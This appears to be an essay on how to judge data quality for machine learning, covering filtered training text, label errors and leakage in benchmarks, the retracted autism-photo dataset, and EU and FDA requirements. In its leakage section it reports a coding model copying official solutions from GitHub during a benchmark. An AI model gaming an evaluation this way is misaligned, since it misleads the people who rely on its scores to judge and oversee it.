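loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

A perfect learner with plenty of data could never do better on dirty text by training on clean text, because training on the dirty text would already give it the lowest possible loss on that text. Real training is imperfect, so training on clean text can work better. One experiment tested this by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents. Models trained on collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly did better, even on collections with more of them. The exception was training with no shuffled documents, presumably because a model has to see a few to cope with them.

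This is close to a task-independent scale of quality, but it depends on the learner and the length of training, and the advantage narrowed as the amount of training text grew. Scores from quality classifiers did not form such a scale, since documents with middling scores were better to train on, in this sense, than the bottom 30 percent or the top 5 percent. The definition therefore supports the everyday idea that scrambled text is worse than readable text, but it does not support treating the scores that developers call quality as measures of it.

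Mohri and colleagues question whether even junk should be removed. They trained models for many passes over either a sample of 670 million tokens or one of five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text. But models with 330 million parameters or more, after enough training, predicted English text best when trained on the whole sample, including the foreign-language pages and the clutter. Adding documents with shuffled words improved the larger models further. These documents still show which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France".

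The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so its models had to train on the same text many times. Part of the advantage of unfiltered text is therefore that there is more of it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* likewise reports that all the unfiltered text, read once, beat strictly filtered text read 32 times, but adds that something in between was probably better than either. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite, with several passes over a small filtered set beating one pass over a larger and less filtered one, as we would expect if unfiltered text is better only with a large model and long training. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the whole of Common Crawl would beat a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest pretraining run. Filtering therefore still makes sense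 for developers with less compute. Blackwell's ideal user would never gain from discarding text, but junk text uses up a real model's limited capacity and training time.

The finding that some models tolerated junk is in some tension with the finding that others failed on noise. Where the bad data was placed may explain the difference. Mohri and colleagues added whole documents of junk, which a large model can learn to recognise and treat separately. Zhang and colleagues put the noise inside good sentences, where the model can't predict it.

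Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be the exception. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen should learn that, just as models trained with reinforcement learning pick up the particular mistakes that a faulty answer key rewards. In a small check of four subjects, they found many more web pages supporting the right answers to exam questions than contradicting them. These subjects have well-established answers, so the check is little evidence about disputed or fast-changing ones.

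### Fit without a single task

One way to apply the idea of fit to a general-purpose model is to treat its task as a weighted collection of uses. If Rᵢ(f) is the risk of model f in use i, and wᵢ is the importance of that use, the total risk is

R(f) = w₁R₁(f) + w₂R₂(f) + …

Text fits the model's purpose if training on it makes this sum low. Duplicates and garbled text waste compute for nearly every use, so removing them lowers the sum almost regardless of the weights. Whether a science page is better than a story depends on the weights.

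Mizrahi and colleagues' results show how much the weights can matter. A model trained on text selected for MMLU alone scored 4.1 points higher on MMLU than one trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks, but 14.8 points lower on Lambada. For a developer who cares only about these two benchmarks, and values a point on each in proportion to its weight, the text selected for MMLU is the better choice only if MMLU has more than 78 percent of the weight.

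Nobody knows the true weight of each use, because people find new uses for a model after its release. Benchmarks stand in for those weights, as the cost of care stood in for need, and uses without a benchmark get no weight. Mizrahi and colleagues found that adding more varied benchmarks to the target improved results on benchmarks outside it, though only after the first five or so. Variety is therefore a reasonable hedge against unknown uses. Larger models may also need less of a compromise, since they do better with lighter filtering and so can learn from text that suits many uses. But the experiments covered only English text, without computer code, and stopped before the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That last limit matters because, in the toxic-text experiment, the pretrained model that looked worse responded better to correction.

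A developer with a specific use in mind can directly set how much different kinds of content count toward quality. The standard educational classifier rates pages by their value for schools and tends to score some subjects, such as science, much higher than others. For a medical language model, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes changing the rating instructions so that a page earned points for its value to medical students and practising clinicians.

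## Does test data have to meet a stricter standard?

Developers choose training text by its effect on benchmark scores, which only makes sense if the benchmarks are sound. Training only has to produce a good model, and a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from because random errors in training largely average out. A test score is a measurement that people use to decide which of two models is better, or whether one is good enough to use, and a fault that does little harm in training may make either decision wrong.

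### What a few wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has two possible answers, and 5 percent of its labels are wrong at random. A model gets a point when it and the label are both right, or both wrong. If its true accuracy is a, its expected score is

score = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

| True accuracy | Expected score | Share of apparent errors where the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
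| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

If 5 percent of test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent, even on a test ten times longer. These label errors matter more as models improve. When a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, most of its apparent errors are real. At 99 percent, five out of six come from wrong labels, so a developer who studies the failures will mostly find labeling mistakes.

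Random errors don't change the order of the models, on average. They shrink every gap between models by a tenth, and anyone who knows the error rate can solve the equation for a. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of language models' safety in different countries, reports 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates taken from actual disagreements. The rankings barely changed, with an average rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The paper notes that this result does not rule out systematic bias.

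Systematic label errors can make the less accurate model score higher. Suppose 5 percent of a test's labels are wrong. Model A is right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, so it scores 94.1 percent. Model B is right only 97 percent of the time, but it makes the same mistake as the labels on half of the mislabelled cases, so it scores 97.0 percent. Any score above 95 percent on this test is suspect, because a model can hardly reach it without reproducing label errors.

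### Label errors in well-known tests

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that clashed with a model's predictions, and five crowdworkers then judged each flagged example (or a sample of them, for the two largest sets). About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten sets, and ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST to 10 percent for a collection of quick sketches. It was about 6 percent for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes that dominated research on image recognition for years.

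Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it largely reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images in the test set rose from about 3 to 9 percent.

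Some of this reversal may come from the method. The algorithm found the errors using a ResNet-50, and an image counted as correctable only if people agreed with the label the algorithm suggested. This favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. The general worry still seems right, since model B above shows that such a reversal can happen under ordinary conditions.

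Tests of language models have similar error rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU contain errors, enough to change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. The Jais developers checked their own Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 questions, including 18 percent of a medical set. Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that errors also spread, because developers build new benchmarks from old ones without rechecking the labels. Land's statistical method reduces the work of checking by flagging suspect questions. Of the flagged questions, 81 percent had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

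The faults in coding benchmarks are larger. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests accept or reject it, so the tests serve as the labels. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious faults, mostly because the tests required something that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, not counting any faulty tasks among the other 362.

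Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found the opposite fault in the same benchmark. They wrote stricter tests for half of the tasks, and these rejected about one in five of the previously accepted fixes from the 30 best systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The fall in score is better supported than the fall in rank. With 500 tasks, a score near 79 percent has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an audit of 254 leaderboard entries, concludes that the leaderboard can no longer reliably rank its top entries. Some of the changes in rank may therefore have been among systems that were never distinguishable.

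OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the successor's 731 tasks are broken too. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Nearly half of those changes affected only the grading files, so the total isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent. Of 27 tasks whose instructions they repaired, every system had failed 18 beforehand, and all the leading systems now solve 15, so it would have been wrong to read those failures as limits of the models.

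### How much a small test can tell

A test can have perfect labels and still be too small. Suppose a model finds 27 of the 30 patients in a test who have a disease, a sensitivity of 90 percent. The usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points either way. Taken literally, that runs from 79 to 101 percent, so the formula is already straining. A better one for small samples (Wilson's) gives 74 to 97 percent. The model might miss one patient in thirty or one in four, and a hospital would probably want to know which.

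Only ill patients help estimate sensitivity. Adding a million healthy ones would give a precise false-alarm rate but would not reduce the uncertainty about sensitivity. Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points takes about 385 ill patients, which means testing about 38,500 people if 1 percent of them have the disease.

Label errors also distort measured sensitivity more when a disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and the labels wrongly mark 1 percent of the healthy patients as ill. That adds 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. A perfect model would flag only the real cases, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50 percent, even though 99 percent of the labels are correct.

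Small tests also make rankings unreliable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, report that when researchers redrew the test set at random from the same families, the winner at predicting school grades changed more than half the time. On the repaired coding benchmark, the top two systems scored 99.4 and 99.1 percent, a difference of two tasks out of 642. Dan and colleagues themselves say that such gaps are not differences in ability. Most researchers don't report the error bars that readers need to judge such gaps. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 195 papers on language and vision that tested a model, and only 26 reported error bars of any kind.

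### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the test reaches the model or the people building it. If a model was trained on a fifth of the test questions and answers, and gets 70 percent of the others right, it can score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 percent. Duplicates within a training set mostly waste effort, but an example that appears in both the training and test sets makes the score wrong.

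In the crudest form of leakage, the same record appears in both the training and test sets, as happened with Covid X-rays that reached researchers through several merged collections. In a subtler form, the two sets contain different X-rays of the same patient, so the model can recognise the patient's ribs. Splitting the data by patient instead of by X-ray prevents this.

Test data for language models often leaks into training data through the web. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. OpenAI's model had also solved 31 tasks that reviewers thought almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written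 reasoning. Broken tasks like this give models that have seen the answers an advantage, because following the instructions alone isn't enough to pass.

Models can also look up answers during the test. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

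Test data leaks most slowly through researchers, who keep the ideas that score well on a public test and drop the rest. After enough years, the whole field has in a sense trained on the test. This seems to do less harm than one might fear. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set from new photographs, following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percent worse on the new set, but their order stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, even though the field had had more time to adapt to the old test when they were built, so the researchers attributed the drop to slight differences in the photographs.

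### Why a random split can't reveal a mismatch

The standard way to get a test set is to hold back a random fifth of the data. This measures overfitting well, but it can't reveal a mismatch between the data and deployment conditions, because a random split draws both parts from the same patients, machines, years and labelling method. A larger test set from the same source only measures performance on that source more precisely.

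A test set drawn from an archive with no children will also contain no children. If the labels record the cost of care, a model that predicts cost will look accurate. Epic's sepsis model performed well under the company's own definition of sepsis and much worse when outsiders tested it using a different one.

Most researchers nonetheless tested models this way. Hutchinson and colleagues found that 175 of the 195 papers used test data from the same distribution as the training data, while 53 used other data, sometimes in addition. They don't regard this as simple negligence. A researcher who wants to know which learning algorithm is better can reasonably hold the data fixed. But someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know what will happen with real people and procedures, so problems arise when they rely on the researcher's score.

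Keeping all the data from one hospital or school out of training and testing on it is a harder test, and can often be done with the same data. It shows how well the model works despite differences between the groups in the data, but it can't reveal a fault they all share.

### From a score to a claim about use

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark like a psychological test, where a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement for a set of models F, A the assumptions, and I the conclusion. They propose stating the conclusion, listing the conditions that would make it follow, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The table applies their conditions to a product that has scored well on the X-ray archive.

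| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| It would score about the same on more films like these | The films are independent of the product, a random sample, and numerous enough |
| It would do as well on other hospitals' films | Its performance is stable across related data and informative about other measures of success |
| It is good at detecting pneumonia | The labels capture the disease, the films cover its varieties, and the score reflects what counts as success |
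| Hospitals should act on its output | The rule for acting reflects the costs of errors, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful side effects |

Each claim relies on the ones above it, so a wrong label or a leak near the top undermines every claim below it. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, since a modest conclusion may hold under weaker ones.

A fifth kind of claim is that nobody could predict the outcome better. The best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge explained only 23 percent of the variation in material hardship and 19 percent of that in grades. But the data covered 4,242 families with 12,942 features, which is far too few families to rule out a better model, and later interviews found influences that the survey had not recorded. The results therefore don't show that lives are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that predictions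 from the data typically available will probably be poor, especially for young people from marginalised groups.

They are more positive about ImageNet. Models' absolute scores drop sharply on other collections of photographs, but their ranking mostly carries over, so the benchmark was a decent guide to progress. Rankings may not carry over as well elsewhere. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that two benchmarks for speeding up software gave conflicting results on 9 of the 28 pairwise comparisons between the same eight entries.

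The quality of test data also depends on the task, and the standard should be strictest for tests meant to support a decision about use. A researcher choosing between two designs needs only their order, which random label errors and a moderate change of setting don't change. High-stakes uses also depend on the level of performance. A hospital, for example, needs to know how many patients the model will miss, and almost every fault described in this section distorts that number.

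When a dataset is famous, people often use it without arguing that it suits their purpose. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (Cech, Wegen and colleagues, 2024) looked at 15 papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of old mailing-list messages whose labels are just the names of the lists. None of the papers analysed whether the dataset suited the purpose. The sample was informal, but chance alone is unlikely to explain finding none in 15.

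### An audit of seven educational datasets

In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tried to develop a routine check for such problems. They audited seven public datasets for predicting outcomes such as grades and dropout, using simple linear models as the reference.

Their four checks use 100 random splits and one harder test. The model must beat guessing the average in at least 90 percent of the splits. Its advantage must be larger than the variation from split to split. It must clearly beat models trained on shuffled labels in at least 80 percent of the splits where they tried this. Finally, it must keep at least half of its R² on whole schools, courses or other groups left out of training. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average,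 and a negative value is worse. A dataset with no recorded groups automatically fails the last check.

| Dataset | Records | R², random split | R², unseen groups | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 32,593 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 4 |
| Dropout | 3,630 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 4 |
| xAPI-Edu | 480 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 4 |
| Entrance Exam | 666 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 3 |
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 3 |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.04 | −8.79 | 1 |
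| MM-TBA | 186 | −0.07 | No groups recorded | 0 |

Entrance Exam and UCI Student passed every check that uses random splits and failed only on unseen groups. This is the audit's clearest support for the mismatch claim, because both datasets would have passed ordinary testing. Small size doesn't explain the failures, since xAPI-Edu is smaller than either and passed. But the two smallest datasets did worst overall, so small size was also a serious problem.

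More powerful models didn't reliably help. On Higher Ed, a random forest raised the R² on random splits from 0.04 to 0.52, but its R² on unseen courses was −13. A developer who tested only on random splits would have thought the problem was solved. But on Entrance Exam, boosted trees reached 0.35 on unseen examination boards, so the linear model was partly responsible for the failure there. Ma and Zhang deliberately judge the datasets by the linear model to expose the weakness in the data, though a dataset that works with a common method is arguably fit for use with that method.

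The negative figures also need care. If they compare the model with the unseen group's own average, as is usual, the model has to beat a baseline that can't be calculated from its training data. It may rank students well and still make predictions that are too high for all of them. Something like this seems to have happened with Entrance Exam, where a logistic model's discrimination fell only from 0.76 to 0.70 on unseen boards. That might be good enough for choosing which students to tutor within one board.

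Ma and Zhang acknowledge other limits. Their thresholds are starting points, seven datasets are too few to generalise from, and UCI Student covers just two schools, so its hardest test amounts to training on one and predicting the other. The audit can also give a misleading result. xAPI-Edu first appeared to fail badly, with an R² of −2.03 on unseen topics, because the features included the topic's name, which is useless for topics absent from the training data. Once they removed it, the dataset passed.

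A GPT model produced MM-TBA's ratings of lecture quality, and most of the features come from transcripts of the lectures, so a model could score well by imitating GPT's ratings, a problem that better modelling can't fix. The release also doesn't identify the teachers, so nobody can test whether a model works for teachers who weren't in its training data.

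## Are some datasets bad whatever they are used for?

MM-TBA, the collection of lecture ratings, failed every check in Ma and Zhang's audit. Someone studying how GPT rates lectures could still use it, as we would expect from the relativity claim. A dataset that was bad for every task would be a serious problem for the claim. The best candidate is probably a set of children's photographs that dozens of research teams used to "detect" autism.

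### Photographs with unchecked labels

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photos of children from websites about autism and added photos of other children from elsewhere on the internet. He posted more than 2,900 of them on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. Half had the label "autistic" and half "not autistic", but he had no clinical records for any of the children.

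In December 2025, The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reported that the publisher planned to retract 38 works and take all but one of them offline. The reporter also found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) describes these as more than 90 papers that had incorporated the data. That count may be slightly too high, since a paper can cite a dataset without relying on it.

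Other publishers followed. The engineering society IEEE put expressions of concern on 25 articles, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, and retractions were still appearing in October 2026. The editors usually explained that nobody had verified the diagnoses and nobody could show that the children's guardians had agreed to the use of the photos. Many of the researchers objected. The *PLOS One* notice *Retraction* (2025) reports that the researchers had chosen the data in good faith and followed what they took to be standard practice in computer science.

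Two journals objected to the data even in papers that used it for tasks other than diagnosis. The *PLOS One* article was about recognising emotions, and the Frontiers notice *Retraction* (2026) concerns an article about robot-assisted therapy. Both journals cited the unconfirmed diagnoses and the missing consent, as other journals had with papers on diagnosis.

### Why high test scores gave no warning

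Beary, Hadsell and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning*, reported 94.6 percent accuracy on 280 test photos from this dataset. The test labels were as unchecked as the training labels, so the score measures how often the model agreed with Piosenka's labels. A model can be right where a label is wrong, or wrong where it is right, only on photos where the two disagree. Therefore

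|model's true accuracy − labels' true accuracy| ≤ share of photos where they disagree

The model disagreed with the labels for 5.4 percent of the children. Its score would be the same whether the labels were accurate or not. If the labels were right for 95 percent of the children, the model was right for about 90 to 100 percent of them, but if the labels were no better than a coin toss, it was right for about 45 to 55 percent.

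The photos of the two groups must still have differed in some way, or the model could not have agreed with the labels so often. Beary and colleagues warned that some photos appeared in both the training and test sets, but these duplicates alone seem unlikely to explain the agreement. If the model was only guessing on the other photos, about 250 of the 280 test photos would need copies in the training set.

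A likelier explanation is that the two groups of photos came from different places. Parents posting in an autism group may choose different pictures from those found through an image search, and Beary and colleagues conceded that the two groups might differ in age. Neural networks are very good at detecting such differences. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network correctly identified which of three large, general image collections a picture came from 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The autism models may have learned a shortcut of this kind, like the Covid models that recognised the source of an X-ray.

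The models may also have picked up a real difference in faces. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher, told The Transmitter that the relation between facial features and autism is a valid research question, because the face and brain develop around the same time. But she and Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, said that facial features can't be used for diagnosis. We can't tell from the test scores how much of the models' success came from faces.

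A test on other photos did reveal a problem. Lu and Perkowski (2021), in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, trained a model on the Kaggle photos and tested it on photos of children in China. The model misclassified 98 of 113 non-autistic children (87 percent) as autistic, compared with 26 of 141 (18 percent) in the Kaggle test photos. They attributed the higher error rate to race, since only 32 of the Kaggle photos showed children who looked East Asian. Race may explain part of the difference, but the Chinese photos probably differed in other ways too.

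Lu and Perkowski also built a better-documented dataset, with photos of autistic children from a rehabilitation centre, and their model reached 95 percent accuracy. This dealt with the unverified diagnoses, and the families had agreed to this use of the photos. But the non-autistic children came from kindergartens and schools, so this model, too, could have learned to recognise the source of the photos. Readers can spot this problem because they know where the data came from, but knowing that doesn't make the data fit for the task.

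Anyone who read how Piosenka had gathered his photos could have seen the problem much earlier. In 2020, Beary and colleagues listed duplicates, unsuitable ages and unconfirmed diagnoses among the dataset's faults, but still proposed diagnosing autism from a picture. In 2021, Akter, Ali and colleagues noted in *Improved Transfer-Learning-Based Facial Recognition Framework to Detect Autistic Children* that most of the photos came from websites and Facebook pages, yet found "no major biases". Their journal, *Brain Sciences*, published Lu and Perkowski's criticism of the dataset five months later and retracted Akter and colleagues' article in 2026.

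### Evidence of unknown origin

People who call a dataset bad may mean that it is worthless as evidence, that nobody should hold or use it, or that a better version exists. The autism photos are open to the first two complaints. Other datasets have only one of these faults, so they make it easier to see how each fault affects the claim that data quality is relative to the task.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle tables that supposedly described patients with stroke and diabetes. They could not find out when, where, why or how the data were collected, but they found 125 studies that had built prediction models on them. There is evidence that three of these models have been used in clinical practice. Retraction Watch reported in *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* that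 the tables contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. One researcher defended his paper by citing 25 others that had used the same data.

Some labels may have no connection with the target. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images that never came with the owners' blood types.

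An unknown origin does so much damage because it also prevents the usual repairs. Nobody can audit a child's label without knowing the child's name or doctor, or reweight cases without knowing what population they came from. If nobody knows how the records arose, they may have nothing to do with anyone's health, in which case they are no more useful than having no data.

A dataset isn't bad just because it is artificial. TabPFN was also trained on artificial tables, but its developers knew how they had made them and tested the model on real tables.

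A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the site were legitimate, and that the stroke and diabetes datasets were for "benchmarking and development", not medical evidence. This defence applies the relativity claim, and it is partly right. A student can use the stroke table to practise writing code or to learn how to spot a suspicious dataset. The defence is less convincing for benchmarking. If somebody invented the numbers, the method that best fits them may not be the one that works best on patients. Gibson and colleagues also limit their verdict to certain purposes, concluding that the data should not inform research or practice.

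### Data that nobody had permission to use

A dataset can be accurate and suited to its task but still be wrong to use. DukeMTMC was a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus, made for testing software that tracks people from one camera to another. Its creators withdrew it in 2019 after critics raised ethical concerns that more accurate tracking labels would not have addressed. One creator apologised for violating the university's rules on research with human subjects.

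Withdrawing the videos did not stop people from using them. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC or one of two face datasets. They could no longer find the original Duke videos, but two derived datasets with images from them were still available. In a 20 percent sample, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, which suggests more than 300 in all. The creators had not clearly told people to stop, and the apology never appeared on the dataset's page.

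Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset withdrawn the same year, also spread through models trained on it. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 18 software repositories that offered such models under commercial licences. They take no position on whether this was legal. Five other derivatives were cleaned versions with fewer wrong images, which improved data quality in the everyday sense but did nothing for the privacy of the people in them.

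The autism photos have also stayed in circulation. Kaggle had taken them down by May 2022, but Piosenka put them on Google Drive, and other users posted copies. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a scathing blog post about such research, describes a copy that had grown to 3,374 images.

A few legitimate uses of the photos may remain. Bishop downloaded them to see what was wrong, and a publisher may need to compare copies to identify affected papers. Peng and colleagues cite a related argument that people should be able to study datasets that have shaped systems in everyday use. These reasons support restricted access for investigators, but not a public download. Teaching about data failure is a weaker reason. A class can learn from the story or practise on the stroke table without looking at the faces of children whose families never agreed to it.

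### Data with a better version

A copy of a dataset with randomly garbled labels is worse than the clean original for every task, but it may still be good enough for some of them. If nobody had kept a clean copy of the X-ray archive, a version with a fifth of its labels flipped would be very useful.

A dataset that looks inferior may contain information that its cleaned version lacks. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports that 56,368 of the 60,317 validation images in a public benchmark of satellite images for mapping also appeared in the training set. Removing duplicates cut the training set from 280,741 images to 15,392. The smaller version is better for comparing models, but only someone with the original can check whether this overlap inflated earlier scores.

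### Does the relativity claim survive?

Defenders of the claim can reply that all these complaints are about purposes or permissions. The autism photos are bad for diagnosis but useful to an investigator. The Duke videos were good for testing tracking software but lacked permission. Good documentation does not prevent misuse either. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how Bishop, asked to review a paper, recognised brain scans she had published herself, and the problem was what others had done with the data.

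A critic can answer that the defence succeeds only by stretching the claim that data quality depends on the task. If a dataset is unfit for every legitimate task, naming the task adds nothing, and the judgement is absolute. And if every objection is counted as a fact about purposes, no dataset could be a counterexample.

The critic is right that some judgements need no particular task. Suppose we call a dataset bad without qualification when

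for every legitimate task t, the dataset is unfit for t

This absolute judgement is built entirely from relative ones, just as Blackwell's ranking is built from comparisons on every decision problem. Defenders of the fit-to-task view can accept it and still maintain that a dataset is bad because of how it would serve its users. Few datasets would meet the definition in full. The stroke table doesn't, because the coding student can still use it, and perhaps the autism photos don't either, because the investigator can use them. But on what is known about them, both are unfit for building any model that people will rely on for facts about patients. That covers so many tasks that a journal editor doesn't need to ask which one a paper addresses.

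Consent is harder for defenders of the relativity claim to account for. Bokulich and Parker judge data by whether using them would achieve the purpose, and the Duke videos could pass that test. It is simpler to treat permission as a separate condition than to write it into the task, as in "track people who have agreed to it". If permission were part of the task, two identical files could differ in quality because one group of people had signed a form and the other hadn't, although a model would learn exactly the same from both. With permission kept separate, the relativity claim remains a good account of what data can show, but it doesn't cover whether anyone may use them.

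Permission depends partly on the use, which is a reason not to judge a dataset acceptable or unacceptable once and for all. Alvares points out that putting a child's picture online isn't agreeing to its use in research, and the families at the Chinese rehabilitation centre agreed to only one study. Dominy describes the Five Safes framework, which covers the project, the people, the setting and the outputs as well as the data. Felix Ritchie, who helped develop it, also wants a register of validated, ethical datasets and wants journals to refuse papers that use anything else. Such a register would probably have excluded the autism photos, but it could have listed the hospital's X-ray archive, which would still be unsuitable for some tasks because it contains no children.

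## How can a dataset be assessed for a high-stakes use?

A register could confirm that the X-ray archive is genuine and lawfully held, but each user would still have to check that it suited their purpose. European law will soon require this check for many high-stakes uses, although it lets developers choose most of the method. Several tools help with parts of the check, but none can complete it until someone specifies the data's intended use.

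### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The data must also reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. Recital 67 applies the same tests to labels.

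Developers must also state what they assume the data measure. For example, a company that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care would have had to write down that it was treating cost as a measure of need, and someone might then have objected to that assumption.

The European Commission's short summary, which is not legally binding, is stricter than the law. It calls for data that are "free of errors" and omits the words "as far as possible". The X-ray archive would fail that standard for every use because some of its labels are wrong.

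These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that will explain how to comply, which were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Most systems already on the market by the new dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so years from now a hospital could still be using a product whose data nobody has checked against Article 10.

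ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards whose first four parts came out in 2024, defines data quality as data meeting an organisation's requirements for a specific context. This combines Crosby's definition of quality (conformance to requirements) with Juran's (fitness for use), since the requirements have to come from the use. The series offers measures, and the organisation decides which matter and what values are acceptable.

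### Two judgements instead of one

The US Food and Drug Administration says that health data submitted by companies as evidence about drugs should be relevant, meaning that they contain the key variables and enough representative patients, and reliable, meaning that they are accurate, complete and traceable to their source. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency applies the same two terms to the training data of AI models that support decisions about drugs. The X-ray archive could be fully reliable in this sense but still not be relevant to children.

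PROBAST+AI, a 2025 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, makes a similar split. It updates the checklist that Roberts and colleagues used on the Covid papers. For a study that tests a model, reviewers judge the risk of bias (whether flaws in the design or analysis could have distorted the results). They separately judge applicability (whether the study's patients, features and outcome match their own question).

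Combining risk of bias and applicability into one grade would hide which problem a study has. A children's clinic might give the same middling grade to a flawless study of adult inpatients and a careless study of children. A better analysis might fix the study of children, but it could not make up for the lack of children in the other study. Reviewers can also assess a study's risk of bias once and publish the result for others to use, whereas each new user has to assess applicability again.

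Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, extend the distinction to whole machine learning systems. In their analogy with drugs, a molecule becomes a treatment only once researchers know the right dose and which patients it helps, and doctors rely on that information even when nobody knows how the molecule works. They want developers to assemble similar information about a model. They call a model ensemble-reliable if it consistently gives adequate outputs in its original setting, and use-reliable if it does so in a new one.

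Films from several hospitals and machines support the first kind of reliability, because they are a reason to think that a model has learned stable patterns. A record of which patients the films came from supports the second kind, because another hospital can compare those patients with its own. A note that a label is only a proxy also supports the second kind, because the new user may need something other than what the label measures.

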